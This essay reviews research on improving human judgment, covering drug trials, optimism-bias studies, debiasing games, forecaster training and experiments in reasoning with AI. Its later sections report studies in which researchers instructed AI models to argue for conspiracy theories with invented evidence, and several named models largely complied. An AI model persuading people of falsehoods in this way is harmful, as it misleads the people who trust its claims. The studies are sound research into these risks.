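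On the drugs, people worked harder and did slightly worse. The drugs had no significant effect on how often people found the best combination, which was about half the time, but the average value of their knapsacks fell. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with a placebo. They also moved items in and out of the knapsack six or seven more times per problem on methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine. The increases in time and moves on modafinil were smaller and not statistically significant. All three drugs reduced the average value gained per move. The first full knapsack people tried on the drugs had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were searching more at random.

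People whose gain per move was above average on placebo tended to fall below average on each of the drugs, and people who had been below average tended to rise above it. Chance variation alone wouldn't explain this reversal, because it would move extreme scores toward the average but not past it. The finding depends on statistical estimates for only 40 people, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, the drugs are most likely to harm people who already think systematically.

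Bowman and colleagues also gave everyone four standard tests of reaction time, planning, working memory and self-control. Neither the test scores nor the drugs' effects on them predicted how the drugs would affect a person's performance on the knapsack problems. This suggests that memory or attention tests may not show whether a drug will improve someone's judgment.

The knapsack trial tests belief only indirectly. People may submit a knapsack because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that they can't find a better one, but they may also submit it because they are bored. Asking them how sure they were that they had found the best combination would have shown whether the extra effort also made them more certain.

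### Good news and bad news

The neuroscientist Tali Sharot has studied beliefs more directly, using a task in which participants estimate how likely they are to experience each of 40 bad events, such as a robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they see how common the event is among people like them. Later, they estimate their risk of each event again.

Sharot's experiments typically find that people change their estimates of risk more after good news than after bad. For example, someone who puts their risk of cancer at 40% and learns that the average is 30% might lower their estimate to 31%, while someone who starts at 10% and learns the same figure might raise theirs only to 14%. If this is a bias, it would leave people too optimistic however much information they received.

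In *Selectively altering belief formation in the human brain*, Sharot, Kanai and colleagues (2012) used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the inferior frontal gyrus, a region towards the side of the frontal lobe that seems to help suppress unwanted thoughts and responses. Ten people received 40 seconds of pulses over the left side, ten over the right side, and ten over a comparison site at the back of the head. They began the task five minutes later. Nine people in the comparison group and all ten in the right-side group revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad, but only four in the left-side group did. The left-side group responded to good news as much as the comparison group did, but responded more to bad news. Their memory for the figures was no different.

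L-DOPA had the opposite effect, making people revise their beliefs less after bad news. In *How Dopamine Enhances an Optimism Bias in Humans*, Sharot, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2012) gave 21 people 150 mg of L-DOPA on one day and a placebo on another, a week apart. Sixteen of the 21 showed the effect. L-DOPA did not change their response to good news. Citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, made no difference in a separate group of 19.

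L-DOPA also seems to have slightly improved people's memory for the figures, though the improvement was statistically clear only for good news. In a trial that measured only memory, the drug might have looked like a mild cognitive enhancer, even though the people taking it made less use of the bad news they had read.

### More accurate, or only less lopsided?

Neither experiment shows whether anyone's final beliefs were more accurate. As Sharot and colleagues note in the L-DOPA paper, a person with no overall bias can still be badly wrong. Someone who overestimates their risk of robbery by 30 points and underestimates their risk of cancer by 30 points has an average error of zero.

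The task also counts moving towards the average as an improvement, even though a person's own risk may differ from the average. A lifelong non-smoker who puts their chance of lung cancer well below the average is probably right, and stimulation that made them raise their estimate would make them less accurate. After bad news, the left-side group ended up closer to the published figures than the comparison group. But Sharot and colleagues warn against concluding that disrupting this region improves learning or decisions in general, and add that some optimism may be useful.

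Shah, Harris and colleagues went further in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016), arguing that the lopsided pattern is a statistical artefact. They compared people with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Such a reasoner combines the average risk with what they know about themselves.

Suppose a woman believes that the average risk of a disease is 40%, and puts her own at 20% because she is fit and has no family history of it. By these estimates, her odds (the chance of getting the disease divided by the chance of not getting it) are 0.25 and the average person's are 0.67, so hers are 0.375 times the average. If she then learns that the true average is 30%, or odds of 0.43, she should multiply 0.43 by 0.375 to get odds of 0.16, and lower her estimate of her own risk from 20% to about 14%. But because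 30% is higher than her first estimate of 20%, the task counts the figure as bad news and her correct revision as a move in the wrong direction.

Even an ideal reasoner can change an estimate more after good news than after bad. If the same woman had thought the average was 20% and then learned that it was 30%, her estimate of her own risk would have risen from 8.6% to the same 14%. That is a rise of 5.3 points, compared with a fall of 6.2 points in the first case, although she was wrong about the average by ten points both times. Shah and colleagues found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own, and concluded that no robust test of it yet existed.

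In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) reply that two earlier studies had asked people to estimate the average risk as well as their own. When the researchers used those estimates to sort good news from bad, the bias remained. Garrett and Sharot also blame Shah and colleagues' choice of events. If most events are rare, people who guess at random will usually guess too high, so they have more room to lower their estimates than to raise them. Simulated participants who answered at random showed a false optimistic bias for rare bad events and a false pessimistic bias for rare good ones, the same pattern Shah and colleagues had found in people.

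Garrett and Sharot then ran a new experiment with 142 people and everyday events, such as arguing with a relative or discovering a new song. They chose events that, on average, about 50% of 227 other people said had happened to them in the past month. For unpleasant events, people changed their estimates by 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For pleasant events, the changes were 8.7 and 7.8 points, a much smaller gap.

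Burton and colleagues reported in 2022 that people also update lopsidedly about neutral events, such as buying laundry detergent, where neither direction is good news. If so, optimism can't be the explanation. In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023), Garrett and Sharot tested 100 people and found no such effect. They also say that Burton's data don't show it, which is too strong. When they pool Burton's 500 participants, one of the four analyses they list is clearly significant (p = 0.001) and the other three narrowly miss significance (p = 0.06 or 0.07). In their own experiment, a quarter of the neutral trials would have changed category if they had sorted them by people's estimates of the average, so the problem that Shah and colleagues identified isn't always negligible.

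Other researchers' results are mixed. In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, healthy people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news about unpleasant events (12.5 points against 8.0), but equally after both kinds of news about pleasant events. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* finds that people commonly revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, which is a different error from optimism. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* compares 58 people tested outside the pandemic with 65 tested during it, and finds that the bias faded during the pandemic. On balance, people probably do discount bad news about misfortunes, but how much depends on the events, the analysis and the circumstances at the time.

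An artefact of the task would affect people with and without the treatment alike, so it can't easily explain the effects of magnetic stimulation or L-DOPA. If those effects replicate, they are real changes in how people respond to bad news. The dispute matters for whether those changes are improvements. If an ideal reasoner would show some of the usual lopsidedness, then removing all of it overcorrects.

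An experimenter could test this with everyday events by asking people a month later which ones had happened to them, then calculating Brier scores for their first and second estimates. If the scores improved more from the first estimate to the second with a real coil than with a sham coil, the stimulation would have made people's beliefs more accurate, regardless of its effect on their optimism.

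### Should the technology aim at biases?

Stammers thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to improving mental capacities that already work well, and too little to removing biases. People often don't notice their biases, and those who do still find them hard to control. The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji made a screensaver that shows her a thousand pictures of people who defy stereotypes, but it is uncertain whether such methods work quickly, slowly or completely.

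Stammers imagines two devices that might do better. The "Heuristic Terminator" would detect whenever the brain took a mental shortcut and force it to reason properly, which would shut down useful shortcuts along with biased ones. Adding a powerful computer to take over the extra work might solve this, but it would mean replacing something that mostly works with a machine. Stammers prefers the "Selective Manipulator", which would erase single associations. A teacher who no longer linked being male with being rational could mark a boy's essay and a girl's by the same standard, while still knowing who wrote each one and how best to word the comments. The science is at an early stage. The experiments Stammers cites reversed particular memory associations in snails and recovered lost memories in mice.

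The knapsack trial supports Stammers's complaint about capacities. Stimulants gave healthy people more drive, which they hadn't lacked, and they used it less well. The first propranolol trial points the other way. The drug appeared to make people better at knowing when they were wrong, a general capacity that healthy people already have to some degree, without targeting any particular bias. If that result had replicated, it would be a good reason to keep working on capacities too.

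Magnetic stimulation of the left frontal lobe comes closest to what Stammers wants, since it changed how people responded to bad news but not to good news. But it acts on a whole region, not on one association. The same region helps people switch between tasks and keep unwanted memories out of mind, and Sharot and colleagues didn't test whether the pulses disturbed either ability. *Supernatural Belief Is Not Modulated by Intuitive Thinking Style or Cognitive Inhibition* describes an attempt to reduce supernatural belief by applying a weak electric current to the matching region on the right side, to strengthen people's ability to suppress intuitions, but belief did not fall.

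Erasing a bias also requires someone to identify it correctly. That may be feasible for the teacher's bias in marking, because researchers can put different names on the same essay and see whether the marks change. Identifying excessive optimism about one's health is much harder. Two people who both put their risk of cancer at 10% may have equally good memories and equally normal brains, yet only one of them may be too optimistic. A clinician would need to know their actual risks to tell which one, and could then simply tell them what those risks are.

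## Training that leaves people better on their own: controlled trials

Telling someone their actual risk of cancer corrects one belief, while training is meant to help them reach more accurate beliefs on their own, including on questions the trainer never raised.

### A video and a detective game

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, paid for an attempt to train people out of their biases. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) gave people in Pittsburgh either a 30-minute video or a computer game that took about an hour. Players of the game looked for a missing neighbour and made decisions based on little evidence. After each of the three levels, experts explained the biases, and players learned how biased their own decisions had been and practised on new problems. The video explained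 the same biases with acted scenes and advice, but gave no feedback or practice.

The first experiment, which 243 people completed, dealt with confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error (blaming someone's character for behaviour that their situation explains). The second, with 238 people, dealt with anchoring, assuming that others think and feel as we do, and judging how likely something is by how typical it looks, as people do in the Linda problem. Everyone took one test before the training, another right after it, and a third online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second.

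Immediately after the game, people's bias scores were 46% lower in the first experiment and 32% lower in the second. By the last test, they were still 35% and 24% lower. The video reduced scores by 19% and 26% immediately, and by 20% and 19% at the last test.

The video was better at teaching people about bias. In the first experiment, viewers scored 69 out of 100 on an immediate test of recognising the biases and telling them apart, while players scored 59, yet the players' own answers were less biased. The game may have worked better because it included feedback and practice, but Morewedge and colleagues didn't test them separately.

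There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking similar tests three times. About a fifth of the people who finished the laboratory session didn't complete the last test. The blind spot result is also hard to interpret, because people rate themselves, and someone who has just watched experts explain the blind spot knows what to answer.

The experiment offers some evidence that the training carried over to new problems. The game covered only three of the six forms of confirmation bias tested, but players improved on the other three as well. Two months later, the improvement was, if anything, larger on the untaught forms (0.65 standard deviations, against 0.24 on the taught ones). Players may have learned a general lesson, or part of the gain may have come from repeating the tests.

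### The racing case

Psychologists had good reasons to doubt that such training would work outside the laboratory. Morewedge and colleagues mention weather forecasters, who are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge, and doctors, who change their preferred treatment when they see death rates instead of the equivalent survival rates. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman has argued that training may teach people to correct a bias when something prompts them, but that nothing prompts them in ordinary life. Another psychologist, Hal Arkes, warned that training could do harm by interfering with useful mental shortcuts.

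Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tried to answer these critics with a study of 290 graduate business students in Paris. The students played the first detective game in a computer room. Before or after playing, they solved a business case in one of their ordinary classes, without knowing the two were connected.

In the case, which resembles the decision to launch the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, a racing team must decide whether to enter a race when its engine might fail. Racing looks attractive if failure is unlikely. A graph of the temperatures at which the engine has failed before looks inconclusive. Only students who compare it with a second graph, showing the races without a failure, can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

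Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% wrongly chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. The trained students were therefore about 19% less likely to make the wrong choice, not the 29% given in the paper's abstract. Students who had played six or seven weeks earlier did slightly worse than those who had played within the previous 11 days (63.2% chose to race, against 56.8%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

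The students picked their own sessions, so keener or more careful ones may have signed up early. The trained group scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, although the game itself could have caused that. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades, and the effect remained. They also made the comparison using only the 50 students who played the game within a day before or after the case, because these students should have been much alike. Half of those already trained chose to race, compared with 86% of those not yet trained.

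A more serious doubt is that the students may have just become warier, not better at reasoning, since withdrawing was both the right answer and the cautious one. Trained students were less confident in their decisions and wrote fewer arguments for racing, but they didn't write significantly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature, which was the key to the case. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence didn't explain the effect, but confidence in a decision is a poor measure of caution. A second case in which the bold choice was correct would have been a better check. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* also notes that this is a single field experiment and needs repeating in other domains.

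### Forecasting world events

In *Better forecasting*, Collins considers the evidence for debiasing training generally limited, but sees training for forecasters as a rare exception. The evidence for forecaster training comes from a four-year tournament, also sponsored by IARPA, in which university teams competed to predict world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, ran randomised trials on its own forecasters.

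*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 1 January 2012, and could change them until the question closed. A randomly chosen group first took about 45 minutes of online training in probability. It taught them to begin by asking how often the event happens in a set of similar cases, called a comparison class. It also taught them to average estimates from different models, polls and expert panels, and warned them about overconfidence and confirmation bias.

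*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates comparison classes with the invasion of Iraq. In 2003 American intelligence agencies were highly confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Chang and colleagues counted 3 of the 18 countries in the Middle East as having such weapons, so an analyst who knew nothing else about Iraq would have started with a probability of about 17%. Iraq's past use of chemical weapons was a good reason to raise that estimate, but Chang and colleagues found no sign that the analysts had considered a starting figure.

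They give these average Brier scores for people who worked alone:

| Year | Untrained | Trained in probability | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The scores are on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so someone who said 50% to every yes-or-no question would get 0.50. In the first year, untrained forecasters did 0.08 better than that and trained forecasters did 0.12 better, which is a good improvement for 45 minutes of training. Mellers and colleagues found that both calibration and discrimination improved, so the training did more than make people cautious.

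Chang and colleagues found that people who took the course at the start of each tournament year were still ahead of the untrained group at the end of it, eight to ten months later. The team revised the course every year, and in at least the first two years forecasters could reread it whenever they liked, so the four years of results don't come from a single lesson. Experience alone seems to have done little. Among untrained forecasters in the second year, those who had already competed for a year scored 0.39, the same as newcomers.

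Part of the gain came from extra effort. In the first year, trained people made 1.58 forecasts per question and untrained people 1.35, and forecasters who updated more often were more accurate. Mellers and colleagues adjusted for the number and timing of forecasts and still found a benefit from training. It is harder to tell which lesson helped. In the fourth year, forecasters who explained a prediction by citing a comparison class did especially well, but questions with an obvious comparison class may have been easier.

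Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, object to the tournament's scoring. The Brier score counted only the days after a person's first forecast, so people could score better by waiting for more news. Schuler and colleagues rescored the four years of forecasts with a formula that accounts for timing and gives later errors more weight. They conclude that probability training may not improve foresight measured this way.

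Waiting can't be the whole explanation, because the trained group also did better when Mellers and colleagues compared forecasts made at the same stage of a question. Among people working alone in the first year, the trained group scored 0.40 in a question's first week, against 0.44 for the untrained group, and 0.29 in its last week, against 0.31. The gaps in the second year were about the same size, but statistically clear only in the middle of a question's run. The training probably did make people more accurate, but the size of the improvement depends on how the analysis treats late starters.

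### Why marking people's answers does little

Training people only by giving them feedback on their answers did not improve their calibration in two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, reported in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025). Participants said which of two urban areas had more inhabitants and how sure they were. Neither of two kinds of feedback helped. One group learned after each answer whether it was correct. Another group also received a score based on a modified logarithmic rule and, after each block of questions, heard whether they had been overconfident or underconfident.

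A single outcome is weak evidence of whether someone's confidence was justified. Suppose a person says 90% but is correct only 70% of the time. Most of their answers will still be correct, and each correct answer is slightly more likely if their confidence is justified (0.9 against 0.7), so it multiplies the odds that they are well calibrated by about 1.3. A wrong answer divides those odds by 3. After ten answers, seven of them right, the combined evidence is still less than 5 to 1 against good calibration, and the person has even that much only if they said 90% every time and kept count.

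Proper scoring rules don't correct overconfidence, because they reward people for reporting the probabilities they actually believe, and overconfident people already do that. People also can't tell from a bad score whether they knew too little or were too sure of what they knew.

The summaries after each block should have solved both problems, and it isn't clear why they didn't. Feedback on calibration did help in an older experiment by Benson and Önkal, *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, in which forecasters made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice also report a modest improvement, from less than half an hour of training with an app, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. They had 153 business students predict college football results over 11 weeks, and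 compared students who were similar apart from the training.

Simply telling people the outcome can help when their error has an obvious direction. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) told people the actual inflation rate after they had predicted it. Someone who predicts 5% and sees 2% learns that they were too high, and by how much. People's forecasts came down, their overconfidence shrank, and both changes lasted after the feedback stopped. But Niu and Harvey report in the notes to their data that the forecasts also became more erratic. In one experiment this cancelled the benefit, leaving forecasts less biased but no more accurate.

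### Learning from a cautious machine

An AI model can show learners how unsure to be about each case, which a correct answer can't. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) reports an experiment in which 300 beginners judged how likely it was that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that is a sign of cancer when there are too many. After studying 40 examples, they judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100, each followed by the prediction of a model that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no model and no answers, and a better Brier score on these raised their chance of winning a $4 bonus.

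Each person saw one of three displays of the same model's predictions. The first showed the model's original probabilities, which were cautious because its developers had trained it to match the pooled judgments of human annotators. For the second, the researchers moved the probabilities closer to 0% or 100% to suit a model that is right 94% of the time, so that more than 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%. This cut the model's calibration error from 0.036 to 0.005. The third showed only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

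Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell by roughly a third, from 0.063 to about 0.043, while the error in the other two groups hardly changed. Accuracy started at around 70% and rose by three or four percentage points in every group.

Everyone had begun far too sure of themselves, with almost half of all answers at 10% or below or at 90% or above. The researchers described this with a curve:

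log-odds of a blast = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β.

A well-calibrated person has an α of 1 and a β of 0, and an α below 1 means that their probabilities are too extreme. In the group with the cautious display, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55, so people were still overconfident, but much less so. If β is 0, cells that people call 90% likely to be blasts are blasts about 65% of the time when α is 0.29 and about 77% of the time when it is 0.55.

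They had learned to be less sure in general, but not which cells to be unsure about. The researchers checked this by using the curve to correct each person's probabilities for general overconfidence. If people had learned to be more confident about the easy cells than the hard ones, the corrected probabilities would have been more spread out at the end than at the beginning. The spread grew slightly, but no more than among people who had seen only the words.

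The well-calibrated display failed because its probabilities matched the model's accuracy, and the learners were much less accurate than the model. A person who is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of 0.0625 if they copy a certainty of 95%, but only 0.0025 if they copy a certainty of 75%. This problem gets worse as the model improves. A perfect and perfectly calibrated model would give a probability of 0% or 100% every time, so a learner would get no more information from its probabilities than from the right answers. All three groups had already seen 100 right answers and could earn a bonus for a good Brier score, but that wasn't enough to improve calibration in the two groups without the cautious display.

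The same reasoning suggests that the cautious display would be bad for someone who was already too hesitant, so a teaching display would have to suit the learner and change as they improved. It could also mislead anyone who thought it showed the model's real certainty. The researchers therefore want developers to keep the accurate probabilities available and to say when they have altered them for teaching.

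The whole experiment took most people less than an hour, so the improvement may have been imitation that wore off by the next day. It also involved only one visual task. More broadly, the researchers say it is largely untested whether exposure to an AI's uncertainty improves people's judgment once the AI is gone.

An AI could do more for learners than show them a model's predictions. An AI tutor could detect that someone keeps misjudging one kind of cell and choose the next examples accordingly, much as the second detective game gave extra questions to players whose answers were biased. The researchers think people may need this sort of teaching to learn which cells to doubt.

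## Reasoning with AI: controlled experiments

Most people who consult an AI system want help with their current question, not practice for later ones. The AI can give them evidence to weigh or an answer they can simply adopt. Researchers have tested both kinds of help, in several cases by secretly instructing the AI to be wrong.

### Arguing with believers

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Each person described a theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A model restated the theory in a sentence, and the person rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory, responding to the person's reasons, and the person rated their confidence again. Confidence fell unusually far for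 this kind of experiment and was still lower two months later.

Many psychologists had expected evidence to have little effect on belief in such theories, because they thought people held them out of group loyalty or distrust of officials. The 2024 experiments didn't show that evidence was what changed people's minds. People might instead have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, or warmed to an unusually patient listener.

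*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations on 2,193 American adults, mostly by changing one feature of the procedure at a time. The 1,290 participants in the first experiment began with an average confidence of 82 in their theories.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard dialogue) | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
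| Told the AI to be brief, which halved its replies | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly mattered. The AI told these people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking them to think about the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The researchers measured belief differently in two further groups and got much the same results as with the standard dialogue.

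Each altered group had only 127 to 164 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more. A friendly tone might still help by a smaller amount. The instruction to avoid facts also removed reasoning and cited sources, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

In the second experiment, with 903 people, confidence fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue and by 1.4 after a chat about an irrelevant topic such as cats and dogs. A single message tailored to the person's theory lowered it by 11.8 points, so most of the effect doesn't require a conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that a human with the same evidence might do about as well, though hardly anyone knows enough to answer every theory a stranger might bring up.

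These results are evidence against the idea that believers ignore evidence. People who distrusted AI also became less confident in their beliefs, though by a smaller amount. But most participants remained believers. After the standard dialogue in the second experiment, average confidence was still 66, and only 23% of those who had started above 50 ended below 50.

The figures also come from ratings people gave on a slider minutes after the AI had argued with them. Some may have lowered their rating to be agreeable, though that wouldn't explain why the AI without facts did so much worse. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, with more education than the average American. A language model classified whether each person had described a conspiracy theory, and in the first experiment this step removed 1,828 of the 3,988 people who had signed up. The researchers then excluded anyone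 whose confidence was below 50. The results apply to theories that the model classified as conspiracy theories, and may not hold for other mistaken beliefs.

### The same method with false claims

Political persuasion also seems to depend on facts. *Just the Facts* cites a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which telling an AI to use a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective way to change opinions on British political issues. If facts are what change people's minds, false ones might work just as well, because people can rarely check them during a conversation.

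*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. In the first experiment, a version of the model GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard GPT-4o, with safeguards, misled people just as readily and about as effectively.

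People in the first experiment also rated the misleading AI's arguments higher, at 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.8 for the AI that argued against the theory. But arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments for it. In the fourth experiment, arguments against a theory also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post on social media.

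When the AI was told to use only accurate arguments, belief rose much less when it argued for a theory (4.6 points) but still fell by 11.0 points when it argued against one. One reason for the smaller rise is that the AI failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead.

But true statements can also mislead. In each of the first three experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, when the AI promoted a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 5 to 12 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Checking each claim separately wouldn't catch this, because an AI can truthfully say that governments have run secret experiments in the past and leave the listener to conclude that the alleged one is real.

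The fourth experiment compared four newer models, all with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly did as the researchers asked and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, so belief fell by 14 points. Whether such a conversation makes someone's beliefs more accurate therefore depends a great deal on how the developer built the model and who instructs it.

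The damage was reversible in the laboratory. After the first experiment, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, and people ended up 5.8 points less convinced than at the start. They were corrected immediately and told that the AI had misled them, neither of which would probably happen to someone misled by a chatbot at home.

### Adopting the machine's answer

When an AI gives evidence, people can evaluate it, but many people just want the answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied this with 1,372 people and seven trick questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Most participants could ask a chatbot for help whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation.

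The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. They opened it on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who could use it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who couldn't, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for a confidence rating on each answer, and people were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong.

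Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. The 80% figure somewhat exaggerates how common it is. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind most easily, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, so some who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake without it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because it reflects people who would otherwise have been right. Even that doesn't prove they failed to think, since some may have read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

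### How often the AI has to be right

In rounded figures, a right answer from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowered it by 15. Suppose the chatbot is right on a share *a* of the questions, and people go on following it as they did in the experiment. The average change in their accuracy is

25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) = 40*a* − 15 points.

This is positive whenever *a* is above 15/40, or 37.5% (36% with unrounded figures). So an assistant could improve people's average score even if it was wrong more often than right. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, and its users averaged about 51%, five points better than people working alone.

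The threshold is low because people found the questions so hard. If someone who gets a share *u* of questions right alone blindly copies the AI on a random share *s* of them, copying adds *s*(1 − *u*) to their accuracy when the AI is right and subtracts *su* when it is wrong. These effects cancel out when the AI's accuracy, *a*, equals *u*, so a blind copier would benefit only from an AI that is more accurate than they are, which in this experiment means above 46%. The real threshold was about ten points lower, partly because people rejected more of the AI's wrong answers than of its right ones. They may also have asked for help mainly on questions they would have got wrong alone.

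The threshold should therefore rise as people get better at the task, and the third experiment supports this. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out after every question whether they had been right. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three in the same way as before.

| Experiment | Right without AI | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | AI accuracy needed to help |
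|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The unaided scores in the third experiment come from only one question per person, so the last column is approximate. Payment and feedback made people more careful, and they rejected 42% of the wrong answers the AI gave them, compared with 20% in the other group. But their unaided scores were also higher, so a wrong answer from the AI still left them almost 19 points worse off than if they had worked alone.

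People can become much more accurate on average by using an AI and still miss most of its mistakes. If the chatbot in the first experiment had been right 90% of the time, its users would have averaged 67%, compared with 46% for people without it. On the 10% of questions it got wrong, they would still have done worse than people without it, and felt just as sure. This matters most when the person's job is to check the AI, as when a doctor reviews an automated diagnosis. If people asked such a chatbot 1,000 questions and accepted its wrong answers as often as they did in the experiment, they would miss about 80 of its 100 errors, and they couldn't rely on their confidence to decide which answers to recheck.

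People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to accept wrong answers, while people with more trust in AI were more likely to accept them. Intelligence therefore seems to give some protection here, unlike in Stanovich and West's experiments on myside bias.

### Learning whom to trust

Shaw and Nave gave people payment and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one helped. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied only the feedback. Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In each of the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer with some students and the wrong answer with others.

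In the version with the strictest test, the fifth conversation was about a question that the student had answered correctly and with about 95% confidence. The AI always argued that they were wrong. The figures show how often students gave up their correct answer:

| | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
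| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, an AI that had just argued for four wrong answers in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. An earlier experiment with questions the students were unsure about had the same result (90% and 89%). Those students said afterwards that the unreliable AI had been wrong somewhat more often than the reliable one, but this suspicion had no visible effect on what they did.

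Feedback helped people recognise a bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to accept a good adviser's mistakes. Of the students who had seen the AI proved right four times, two-thirds then let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. A track record is a sensible guide to how far to trust an adviser, but it can't show when a reliable one is making its first mistake.

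Students also had high trust in the AI from the start, and mostly became more sceptical only when they saw it get things wrong. In a fourth experiment, people talked to either an AI or another participant, each given the same instructions to persuade them. They ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time.

People who knew something about the subject were somewhat protected against false claims. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when people had been 90% sure of the opposite answer, the AI persuaded them of true claims about 17 percentage points more often than false ones. When people had been only 50% sure, the difference was about one point. This is a problem because people usually consult an AI about things they don't know, and often nobody tells them later whether the answer was right.

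### Ignoring good advice

People can also make too little use of an AI. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's recommendation, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could change their estimate. Before the recommendation, 61.8% of estimates were on the correct side of 50%, and afterwards 66.2% were. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so participants' accuracy improved by less than a third of what it would have if they had always copied the AI.

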